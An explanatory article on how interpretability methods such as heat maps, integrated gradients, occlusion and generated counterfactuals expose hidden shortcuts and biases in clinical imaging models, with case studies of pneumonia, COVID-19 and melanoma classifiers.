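# Using interpretability methods to find hidden biases in clinical AI models

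## What is a hidden bias in a clinical model, and why can a good test score conceal it?

Clinical AI models take information about a patient, such as an X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a hospital record, and return a diagnosis, a risk estimate or written advice. Many are black-box models, which people cannot follow from input to output because they are too complex or because their owners keep them closed. Outsiders can see a closed model's outputs but not its internal values. Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out what a model's output depended on. In medicine, they are used in part to look for hidden bias, which is a systematic dependence on something clinically irrelevant or unfair that ordinary accuracy figures do not show.

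### How developers train and test a model

A developer starts with past cases, each with a label, which is the answer the model should give (for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. A model could do well by memorising its training cases, so the developer holds some cases back. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) put 70% of their patients into a training set and 10% into a tuning set, which they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The remaining 20% were the test set, which played no part in training.

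The usual summary of such a test is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and reached an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, even though women at extreme risk would then receive estimates far too low to justify advanced surgery. The AUC also takes no account of why the model ranked one patient above another, so a high AUC can conceal a hidden bias.

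### The portable machine

In a hypothetical example, Hospital A has a fixed X-ray machine and a portable one that staff wheel to the bedside. The hospital uses the portable machine for 90% of its ill patients and 10% of its healthy patients, and the fixed machine for the rest. A developer trains a model on these images, and the model learns only to classify patients as ill if they were imaged on the portable machine and healthy if they were imaged on the fixed one.

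The developer now tests the model on 100 ill and 100 healthy patients from hospital A whose data it has never processed. It classifies 90 of the ill and 90 of the healthy correctly, an accuracy of 90%. The AUC is also 0.90, because the model ranks 81% of the ill–healthy pairs correctly and 1% wrongly, and the remaining 18% are ties, which count half.

In hospital B, the choice of machine is unrelated to illness. Suppose the hospital images half of each group on the portable machine. The same model is then right about 50 of the 100 ill patients and 50 of the 100 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The exact share does not change this result. If the hospital imaged 80% of each group on the portable machine, the model would be right about 80 ill patients and 20 healthy ones, which is still 100 out of 200.

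The machine is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may fail elsewhere. Testing on held-out patients protects against memorising, but it does not expose this shortcut, because those patients come from the same hospital with the same practices and the cue works as well for them as it did in training.

Zech and colleagues found this problem in a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH set. A model they trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai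 test patients by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. The model scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so a good part of the 0.931 must have come from telling the two hospitals apart.

They then tested this by training the model on sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on held-out patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on held-out patients from the same hospitals rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the unequal case is far larger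 than chance would explain.

Researchers can also expose a shortcut without going to a new hospital, by matching the patients in the test set. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers paired the fracture patients with patients without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the pairs on hospital variables, such as the scanner, it fell to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Shortcuts are common, but not every high score depends on one. Another team's fracture model still had an AUC of 0.99 after the same procedure, although the researchers had fewer variables to match on in that case.

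Testing at other hospitals is the standard remedy, but developers do it less often than one would hope. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large general-purpose models to medical images and could confirm an independent external test in 173. Such testing can also miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that detects the drain may therefore do well in every hospital but still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

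When a model answers written questions about images, the cue can even be in the wording of the test questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. Using only patterns in the wording, it beat the leading image-reading models of the time on the held-out questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

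### Three sources of bias

Shortcuts are one of three sources of bias, and the differences matter because no single method finds all three. Known shortcuts in medical images include the hospital, the scanner manufacturer, a surgeon's pen marks on the skin and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). How heavily a model relies on such a cue depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the label in the training data. Müller and Berens (2026) confirmed this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* by varying the correlation.

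Bias can also enter through a label that measures the wrong thing. A well-known example is a risk score that predicts the cost of a patient's care when the hospital wants to know who needs care. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, stress that even a "perfect" model, with no error on its training data or on a matching test set, would reproduce the bias of the dataset, because the test labels contain the same mistake. To measure the effect, they took image collections with good labels and changed the labels of a random 25% of the ill patients in one group, such as women or older people, to healthy. They trained models on the corrupted labels and tested them on the correct ones. When a network could easily recognise the group from the image (an AUC above 0.9), accuracy dropped mainly for the mislabelled group. When it could not, the loss was not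 statistically significant, because the model had to apply one rule to everybody and the other group's correct labels outweighed the false ones. A developer who has only the corrupted labels cannot run this comparison, and the model could still score well on a test that uses them.

The remaining source is under-representation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test patients belong to a group in which the disease looks different, and the training data included few patients from that group. The model is right for 60% of the group and 92% of everyone else, which makes it right for 904 patients overall. Someone who sees only the overall accuracy of about 90% can't tell that the model was wrong for 20 of the 50 patients in the group.

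Methods that mark the influential parts of an image or alter the input can in principle reveal a shortcut, because the cue is in the input. They will usually not reveal a bad label, because a model that predicts the wrong target from real signs of disease produces an explanation that looks medically sensible. However, if the labels are wrong for only one group, the model may come to depend on features that identify that group, and these methods can show that dependence. They also do not reliably reveal under-representation, because a model can use the right part of the image and still make errors. Detecting under-representation requires counting errors separately for each group, using trusted labels. A reassuring explanation is therefore evidence against a shortcut, but only weak evidence against bad labels or under-representation.

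Deciding which dependences count as biases also takes judgement. Old age makes a hip fracture more likely, so taking age into account does not in itself make a model wrong. Jones and Glocker argue that every measure of bias rests on assumptions about what causes what, including ethical assumptions about which influences a model may keep. Someone with clinical knowledge has to make those assumptions, because they do not come from the data.

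### Containing information and using it

Medical images contain a great deal of information about the patient and the hospital. Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00, and Jones and Glocker trained networks that recognised patients' race from chest X-rays. These results show that the information is available, but not that a diagnostic model uses it.

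Phuntsho and colleagues insist on this distinction between a cue being present and a model using it. To prove use, they ask for an intervention: changing the suspected cue without changing the clinical content, breaking the link between cue and label, or comparing images of the same tissue from different scanners. They describe an experiment on UNI, a model for microscope slides, in which an added processing step suppressed information about the hospital. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for recognising disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. UNI's internal representation had contained far more information about the hospital than the disease task needed. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues provides evidence of both presence and use. They trained a network that identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images,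 which shows only that the images contained the cue. Their experiment with unequal pneumonia rates shows that the diagnostic models used it.

### What an explanation can be

The most common form of explanation is an attribution, which assigns each input (a pixel, a word or a measurement) a number for how much it contributed to one output. For the portable-machine model, a good attribution would assign a high number to whatever in the image identifies the machine, perhaps a printed label in the corner, and a number near zero to the lungs.

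That explains one prediction but not how the model behaves in general, since the image may be unusual or the model may use a shortcut only for some patients. To describe general behaviour, an investigator has to combine attributions from many patients or test a stated rule ("the score rises when the corner label is present") on many cases.

Attributions are normally post-hoc, which means that a separate procedure computes them after training, for a model that nobody can read directly. Developers can instead build a readable model, such as a points score whose six items and weights fit on a card. If hospital A's developer had done this and included the machine as an item, the card would list "portable: 5 points", and any doctor could question it. A readable model can still have the bias, but doctors can see it. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a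 review for radiologists, it is disputed whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy.

A post-hoc explanation may also be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. The same review contrasts it with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation matches what a clinician expects. If a model relies on a label in the corner of an image, an explanation that highlights the label is faithful but implausible, and it reveals the shortcut. Highlighting the lungs instead would be plausible but unfaithful, which is more dangerous because nobody can tell such a picture from a correct one by looking at it.

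### How much access the investigator has

Which of these methods are available depends on what the model's owner provides. In the table, "activations" are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input.

| Access | What an investigator can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Full model and training data | Read and alter activations, retrain the model, count how often a cue and a label coincide in the training data | Little in principle; time and money set the limit |
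| Model only | Read and alter activations, compute attributions from them, run the model on new cases | How the labels came about and which patients the training data covered |
| Scores only | Submit real or altered cases and compare the scores, count errors by group | Everything inside the model |
| Published documents only | Check the stated training population, labels and test results | How this particular model behaves |

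Researchers disagree about how much an audit can establish from scores alone. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard the ability to query the model as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the same training data can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. Auditors therefore cannot determine how the finished model behaves from documents or even from the data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that querying the model is not enough, because auditors cannot try every possible input and test only those they think of. A model can also pass simple tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased.

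The portable machine example supports both positions. An investigator who has only the scores but already suspects the machine can cover the corner label on a few hundred X-rays and see the scores change, but without that suspicion would have no reason to try this. An investigator with the training data could quickly find the 90% and 10% figures by tallying diagnoses against machines, but would need the model itself to show that it had learned to rely on the pattern.

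## How do heat maps show what a model used in a medical image, and how far can they be trusted?

A heat map, also called a saliency map, shows an attribution for an image as colour over the picture. It can give an investigator a first reason to suspect that the model relies on a cue such as the portable machine's corner label. Different methods can produce very different maps for the same model and image.

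### Four ways to compute a heat map

A slightly less crude version of the portable-machine model shows how the procedures differ. Suppose the model takes only two numbers from each X-ray, both between 0 and 1: the brightness m of the portable machine's corner label and the cloudiness c of the lungs. Its score for illness is

f = min(10m, 5) + c

The label adds up to 5 points to the score, reaching that maximum once its brightness is 0.5. The lungs add at most 1 point. A patient with m = 1 and c = 0.4 has a score of 5.4, with 5 points coming from the label.

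The plain gradient measures how much the score changes when one input changes by a tiny amount:

Gᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is one input (in a real image, one pixel) and f is the score for one diagnosis. A single backward pass through the network, similar to those used in training, gives the gradient for every pixel. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the lungs and 0 for the label, because making a bright label slightly brighter or dimmer doesn't change the score. The map would be dark over the label, even though the label contributed most to the score. Researchers call this problem saturation.

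Integrated gradients were designed to avoid it. The method starts from a baseline image x′ that stands for missing information, such as a black or uniformly grey picture, and blends it step by step into the real image x. It averages the gradient over all the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image), and software approximates the integral with a few dozen steps. With a baseline of m = 0 and c = 0, the label's gradient is 10 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages 5, so the label receives 5 and the lungs receive 0.4. The attributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, which here is 5.4. The method's weakness is that the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. The first factor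 is zero for any pixel that has the same value in both images, so with a black baseline, a black border receives no attribution even if the model depends on it.

Occlusion needs no gradients. The investigator covers a region R, usually with a grey square, and records how far the score falls:

O(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Sliding the square across the picture produces a map. In the example, covering the label lowers the score from 5.4 to 0.4, so the label again receives 5. Occlusion can miss cues that duplicate each other. If the X-ray had two bright labels and the model added their brightness before applying the 5-point cap, covering either one alone would leave the score unchanged, and both would receive zero. Ordinary X-rays also do not contain grey squares, so the score may change because of the square itself rather than what it hides.

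Grad-CAM works on an inner layer of a convolutional network, a common type of image model that scans a picture with small learned filters. The last layers of such a network contain a stack of coarse grids, known as feature maps, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over the map's Z cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

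wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(u,v), summed over all cells (u,v)

L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v))

The cells that remain bright mark where patterns that raise the score occur, and the software stretches this small grid over the full picture. The grid can be very coarse. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on X-rays 320 pixels wide. Its last feature maps have 10 by 10 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a small corner label can fit inside one cell without showing up separately on the heat map.

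### Why attention weights are not an explanation

Many newer image models are transformers, which contain something that resembles a ready-made heat map. A transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The transformer that Chapagai and colleagues tested has 400 patch tokens and one extra token, from which it computes the diagnosis. In every layer, each token gathers information from all the tokens. The share that token i takes from token j is the attention weight:

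aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ·kₙ/√d)

The network computes two lists of d numbers, qᵢ from token i and kⱼ from token j, and the weight aᵢⱼ is large when the lists match. The weights for token i are positive and add up to 1 over all tokens j. The new content of token i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information taken from token j.

A picture of the weights leaves out vⱼ, the information each patch carries. Suppose the diagnosis token gives a weight of 0.9 to a corner patch whose information adds nothing to the pneumonia score, and a weight of 0.1 to a lung patch whose information is worth 5 points. The corner then contributes 0 points and the lung 0.5, but the corner looks brighter in the picture. A label that decides the diagnosis could also look dim because its weight is small.

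Attention weights are also hard to read as a map of the image because, after the first layer, each token already mixes information from other patches. A weight on the "corner" token in a late layer is therefore not a weight on the corner of the image. A standard vision transformer has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights in each, which gives 144 possible maps. A model that checks an X-ray for 14 findings in one pass has the same attention weights for all of them, including those it rules out. According to *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), an audit of medical models that answer questions about images, researchers on language models also dispute whether attention weights faithfully reflect what a model used. The weights describe how information moved through the network, but showing that a patch affected the answer requires further evidence, such as from gradients or occlusion.

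### One planted marker, different maps

These methods are hard to check on real images because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial written for the medical imaging conference MICCAI, addresses this by giving the model a known shortcut. It takes 4,708 chest X-rays of children, adds a bright square to the top left corner of every pneumonia image and the bottom right corner of every normal one, and trains a small convolutional network on them. The network classified all the marked test images correctly but only 67.1% of the same images without markers. On one pneumonia image, painting both corners grey reduced the predicted probability of pneumonia from 100% to 40%. The model therefore used the marker, and a faithful map should highlight it.

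The last column of the table gives the share of each map's total attribution that fell on the marker in that image. The marker covers 1.6% of the image.

| Method | Access it needs | Model runs per image in the tutorial | Share on the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Model weights | 1 | 26% |
| Integrated gradients | Model weights | 32 | 57% |
| Grad-CAM | Model weights and activations of an inner layer | 1 | 2% |
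| Occlusion | Scores only | about 225 | nearly 100% |
| Attention weights | Activations | 1 | not tested |

None of these methods needs the training data, and occlusion works even on a closed model if the owner allows enough queries. Grad-CAM highlighted the marker barely more than a uniformly coloured map would have. Someone who looked only at the Grad-CAM map would have judged the model sound, even though it depended heavily on the marker, a meaningless square.

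Occlusion did so well partly because the set-up suited it. The sliding square was exactly the size of the marker, and the model's confidence was so high that covering other parts of the image hardly changed the probability. A test on a single image and a small network can't rank the methods, but it does show that a popular method can miss a shortcut the model is known to use.

### The COVID-19 audit

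The best-known use of heat maps to expose a medical shortcut dates from the first year of the pandemic, when many groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind to find out what the networks had learned, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team created and audited hundreds of models, because training involves chance and the same instructions can produce different ones.

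The study used two datasets. Dataset I followed the usual practice of the time. Its 408 images of COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites, and its 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from the NIH hospital in the United States. Any feature that distinguished the two sources, however trivial, therefore predicted the label perfectly. Dataset II looked much safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and were published by the same research team. It had 1,596 images with COVID-19, from several hospitals, and 96,270 without, from one hospital and an earlier period.

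The models had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on. On images from the other dataset, their AUC was 0.70 or 0.76, depending on which dataset they were trained on. Measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, they lost about half of their apparent skill. The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks lost just as much, so the model's complexity was not the cause. The Valencia dataset could also have been harder because some patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs in the lungs. However, the drop remained when the researchers counted only images on which a radiologist had noted evidence of the disease.

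The drop suggested a shortcut, so the team used heat maps to look for it. They computed the maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines instead of one. The baselines were training images without COVID-19, so each map showed what made an image differ from a typical negative one. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources, or arrows and notes that appeared only in the images taken from publications. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In the map for one COVID-19 patient, the brightest areas were the two bottom corners. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places, and the differences there probably came from how staff had positioned the patients.

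The researchers also swapped the side markers between one image with COVID-19 and one without. The model's score was in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where 0 means a probability of 50% and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After the swap, the score for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37. As a control, the researchers replaced 1,000 random patches of the same size, and none of these replacements lowered the score as much.

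A score of 10.00 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of COVID-19, and 4.37 to odds of 79 to 1, or a probability of almost 99%. The marker therefore had a large effect, but the model would have diagnosed COVID-19 without it. The effect was larger in the negative image, where adding the marker from the positive image raised the score from −13.86 to −0.01, or from roughly one chance in a million to an even chance. Only 4 of 1,000 random replacements raised it more. In another negative image, the team moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, and the score rose from −11.24 to −4.77. Each experiment tested a single image, so these results show only that a marker or the position of the shoulders could sway the model. The evidence that shortcuts affected the models generally comes from the fall in AUC.

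These figures all come from the October 2020 preprint. DeGrave and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. An article about it from their department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, also reports that performance fell by half on external images and that the maps highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm. In the article, DeGrave says that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent, although at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for unclear purposes. Janizek adds that a model may seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many images.

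Even the external scores may have overstated how well the models recognised COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about equally well in both datasets. A model that used such cues could keep part of its score at a new hospital without recognising the disease. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

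### Does the map depend on the model?

The COVID-19 maps led to a suspicion that testing confirmed, but not every convincing map is trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that any map should pass if it is to explain a particular model.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This gradually destroys everything the network has learned, so its maps should change completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map when the whole network was random, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using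 a trained model.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. Such a network performs no better than chance on new images. In their medical example, an explanation that stays the same after diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans cannot have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis. The heat maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM again changed, while those from guided backpropagation still marked most of the object in the picture.

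Integrated gradients had mixed results. Once the top layers were random, the pattern of positive and negative attributions no longer matched the original. But the strength of the attributions, ignoring their sign, still traced the object, and in one series of maps a bird remained recognisable after the researchers had randomised many layers. This happens because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image's outlines appear in the map regardless of what the model has learned. Expected gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used, involve the same multiplication. A side marker could therefore have been highlighted partly because it is bright and sharply outlined, so the swapping experiment is a necessary part of their evidence.

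*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some purposes.

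Passing the weight test is also weak evidence that a heat map can be trusted. Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on their two chest X-ray networks. After they randomised the output layer, the Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the originals (0.030 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for the transformer), so both passed. But the networks' Grad-CAM maps did badly in comparison with radiologists and were almost useless for detecting errors.

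### Comparing the maps with radiologists

Another way to judge a heat map is to check whether it highlights the place where a radiologist sees the disease. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the main study of this kind, which Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and their colleagues published in 2022. They compared seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the reference. Three other radiologists independently outlined the findings and marked the single most representative point of each, so that the maps could be compared with human performance.

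Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but it did worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, the brightest point of its map fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose, and for lung lesions 65.9% less often. On a stricter measure, the overlap between the highlighted area and the outline, Grad-CAM was 24.0% worse on average, although it beat the radiologists on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (lung tissue that has filled up or collapsed). The maps did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid.

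The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point was on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to locate a thin tube. Or the model may have recognised these patients by something else in the picture, in which case the map was right and had revealed a shortcut. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures whether the map highlights what a person would expect (plausibility), not whether it shows what the model used (faithfulness). This is a serious limitation for someone looking for hidden bias.

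### What newer evaluations have found

Four years later, Chapagai and colleagues found that the gap remained, using the same radiologists' reference for 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. The radiologists scored 88.8%.

Their main question was more practical: can a map warn a doctor that a particular answer is wrong? They trained both networks on NIH images and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were false alarms, so a warning would have been valuable. For each map, they calculated how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

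E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

A map of uniform colour has an E of 1. If plausible maps accompany correct answers, E should be higher for true findings than for false alarms. For the convolutional network, it was typically between 1.55 and 1.67 for both. When E was used to separate true findings from false alarms, its AUC was 0.484 at the NIH and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than guessing, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the cut-off for a positive finding, did better at all three sites, with AUCs between 0.607 and 0.685.

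Combining the two barely improved error detection. When the researchers fitted an error detector on NIH patients, adding E never raised its AUC by more than 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse. Maps that concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so the relationship learned at the first hospital was reversed at the second. Two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, showed a similar change between the hospitals, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM. Much of it probably arose because the hospitals had different mixtures of findings.

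Some algebra explains why a false alarm can have such a respectable map. DenseNet-121 computes its score by averaging each feature map over the grid and adding up the averages with fixed weights. Write M(u,v) for the weighted sum of the feature maps in one cell, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The score is then

score = constant + (1/Z) Σ M(u,v)

A heat map shows how much each part of the image contributed to the model's score, so it isn't an independent check on that score. A confident false alarm has a high score because some part of the image strongly resembles disease. In a chest image, that part is usually inside the chest, so the map looks reasonable even though the prediction is wrong.

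E is a crude measure, and the study had no doctors read the maps. It also tested whether maps reveal individual mistakes, which is a different task from finding a shortcut that affects thousands of images. Still, many products and papers show a heat map beside each prediction on the assumption that a reader will notice when something is wrong, and these results give that practice little support.

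Heat maps have not improved as the models have changed. Grad-CAM maps for the transformer were close to uniform, with typical values of E between 0.98 and 1.21, and they agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP. *Attention Without Grounding* also found problems in vision-language models, which produce written answers about an image. It used three tests. The map had to overlap more with the radiologist's box than with shifted or randomly placed boxes, it had to match detailed outlines of the findings, and covering its brightest patches had to affect the output. The last test took 256 model runs per case. Every vision-language model in the audit failed at least one test, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three. This is compatible with the poor results for classifiers at Stanford, because a map can be clearly better than a random box and still much less accurate than a radiologist.

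*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reports that earlier work on transformer explanations reached inconsistent conclusions across tasks and types of model. It adds that a map can overlap with a tumour merely because of the image's structure or how it was prepared. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a method validated on one model will work on another.

One way to make a heat map faithful to the model is to build it into the model's design. *MedicalPatchNet* divides a chest X-ray into patches, classifies each one separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is known exactly rather than estimated afterwards. Its average AUC was slightly lower than a standard network's, at 0.907 against 0.908 on ten findings and 0.902 against 0.911 on all 14. Over all 14, it also detected fewer of the positive cases (76.3% against 79.8%). The map shows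 how much each patch contributed to the result, but not what in the patch was responsible.

### A place is not a cause

No heat map shows which feature in a bright area the model used. A collapsed lung and the drain that treats it lie in the same part of the chest, so a model that detects the drain could produce the same bright area as one that detects the collapse, and a radiologist would approve of both maps.

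Some cues are spread across much of an image. In a study of pneumonia models, Zech and colleagues examined how a network could recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. They divided each image into 49 cells and calculated the network's prediction from each cell alone. Across 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, because technicians at each hospital place a characteristic metal token there to mark the patient's side. But so much of the image contributed that the researchers had to subtract the heat map's average level to make the token stand out. Someone who saw only the finished map might have concluded that cropping out the token would solve the problem, even though most of the remaining image also identified the hospital.

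The same team trained another network to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It classified all 6,254 test images correctly. This mattered because pneumonia was more common among patients on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers found part of the reason for the network's accuracy only later, when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Because the reversal affects every pixel, a heat map could not have shown it as a bright spot.

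Subtler differences of this kind occur in public data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one specific cue. In COVIDx, a widely used public collection, sharpness and contrast alone helped to separate COVID-19 images from the others, but they did not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. A heat map of a model that relied on sharpness would probably highlight ribs and blood vessels, because that is where the edges are, and a doctor could easily conclude that the model was using anatomy.

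Testing whether a highlighted area affected the model's answer requires changing the image. Occlusion does this, but only by removing things. The marker swap in the COVID-19 audit was more informative because it replaced one realistic marker with another and compared the effect with that of random patches. The swap was possible because a side marker is easy to cut out and paste. Testing cues that can't be cut out, such as the sharpness of an X-ray or the texture of a lung, requires images in which only that property has been changed.

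## What do generated images reveal that heat maps cannot?

Warm light makes every pixel of a photograph slightly pinker, so the tint cannot show up as a bright spot on a heat map. The same is true of the black-and-white reversal in the Mount Sinai X-rays. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) ran into this limit when they computed heat maps for a melanoma classifier with three methods, including Grad-CAM and expected gradients. They learned only that the classifier might concentrate on the lesion, and even that depended on the method.

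Counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a case that make the model answer differently, were more informative than heat maps. In the versions that the classifier scored as more malignant, the lesions were darker or redder or had more colours, features that a dermatologist can name and judge.

### Drawing on the skin

The simplest way to alter a case is to change the patient's skin and photograph it again. Surgeons often mark suspicious lesions with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether this ink affected a melanoma classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink, through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin.

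The classifier raised false alarms for 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. It detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked photographs, only 3 false alarms remained, fewer than the 17 in the unmarked photographs. Something else around the lesions may therefore have raised the scores too, although cropping also changes how much of the picture the lesion fills.

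The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink tended to raise the scores of harmless and malignant lesions alike, so their ranking stayed mostly the same, but dozens of harmless moles rose above the cut-off. The researchers suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training data. Scale bars can have a similar effect. Winkler, Sies and Fink added scale bars to images, and four of them reduced the share of harmless moles classified correctly to between 0% and 43.9%.

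Such before-and-after tests are strong evidence that a model uses a cue, because they compare each lesion with itself. But they can only test cues that somebody already suspects, and they can't test cues that nobody can alter, such as the texture of a patient's skin.

### Training a generator against a fixed classifier

A generative model can find influential features without being told what to change. DeGrave and colleagues adapted a technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It takes a finished classifier f, keeps its weights fixed, and trains a second network, the generator G, to alter images. The generator receives a photograph x and a target c, which is one of ten bands of the classifier's score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Training pushes the generator towards three goals:

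- Target output: the classifier's score for the altered image, f(G(x, c)), should fall in band c.
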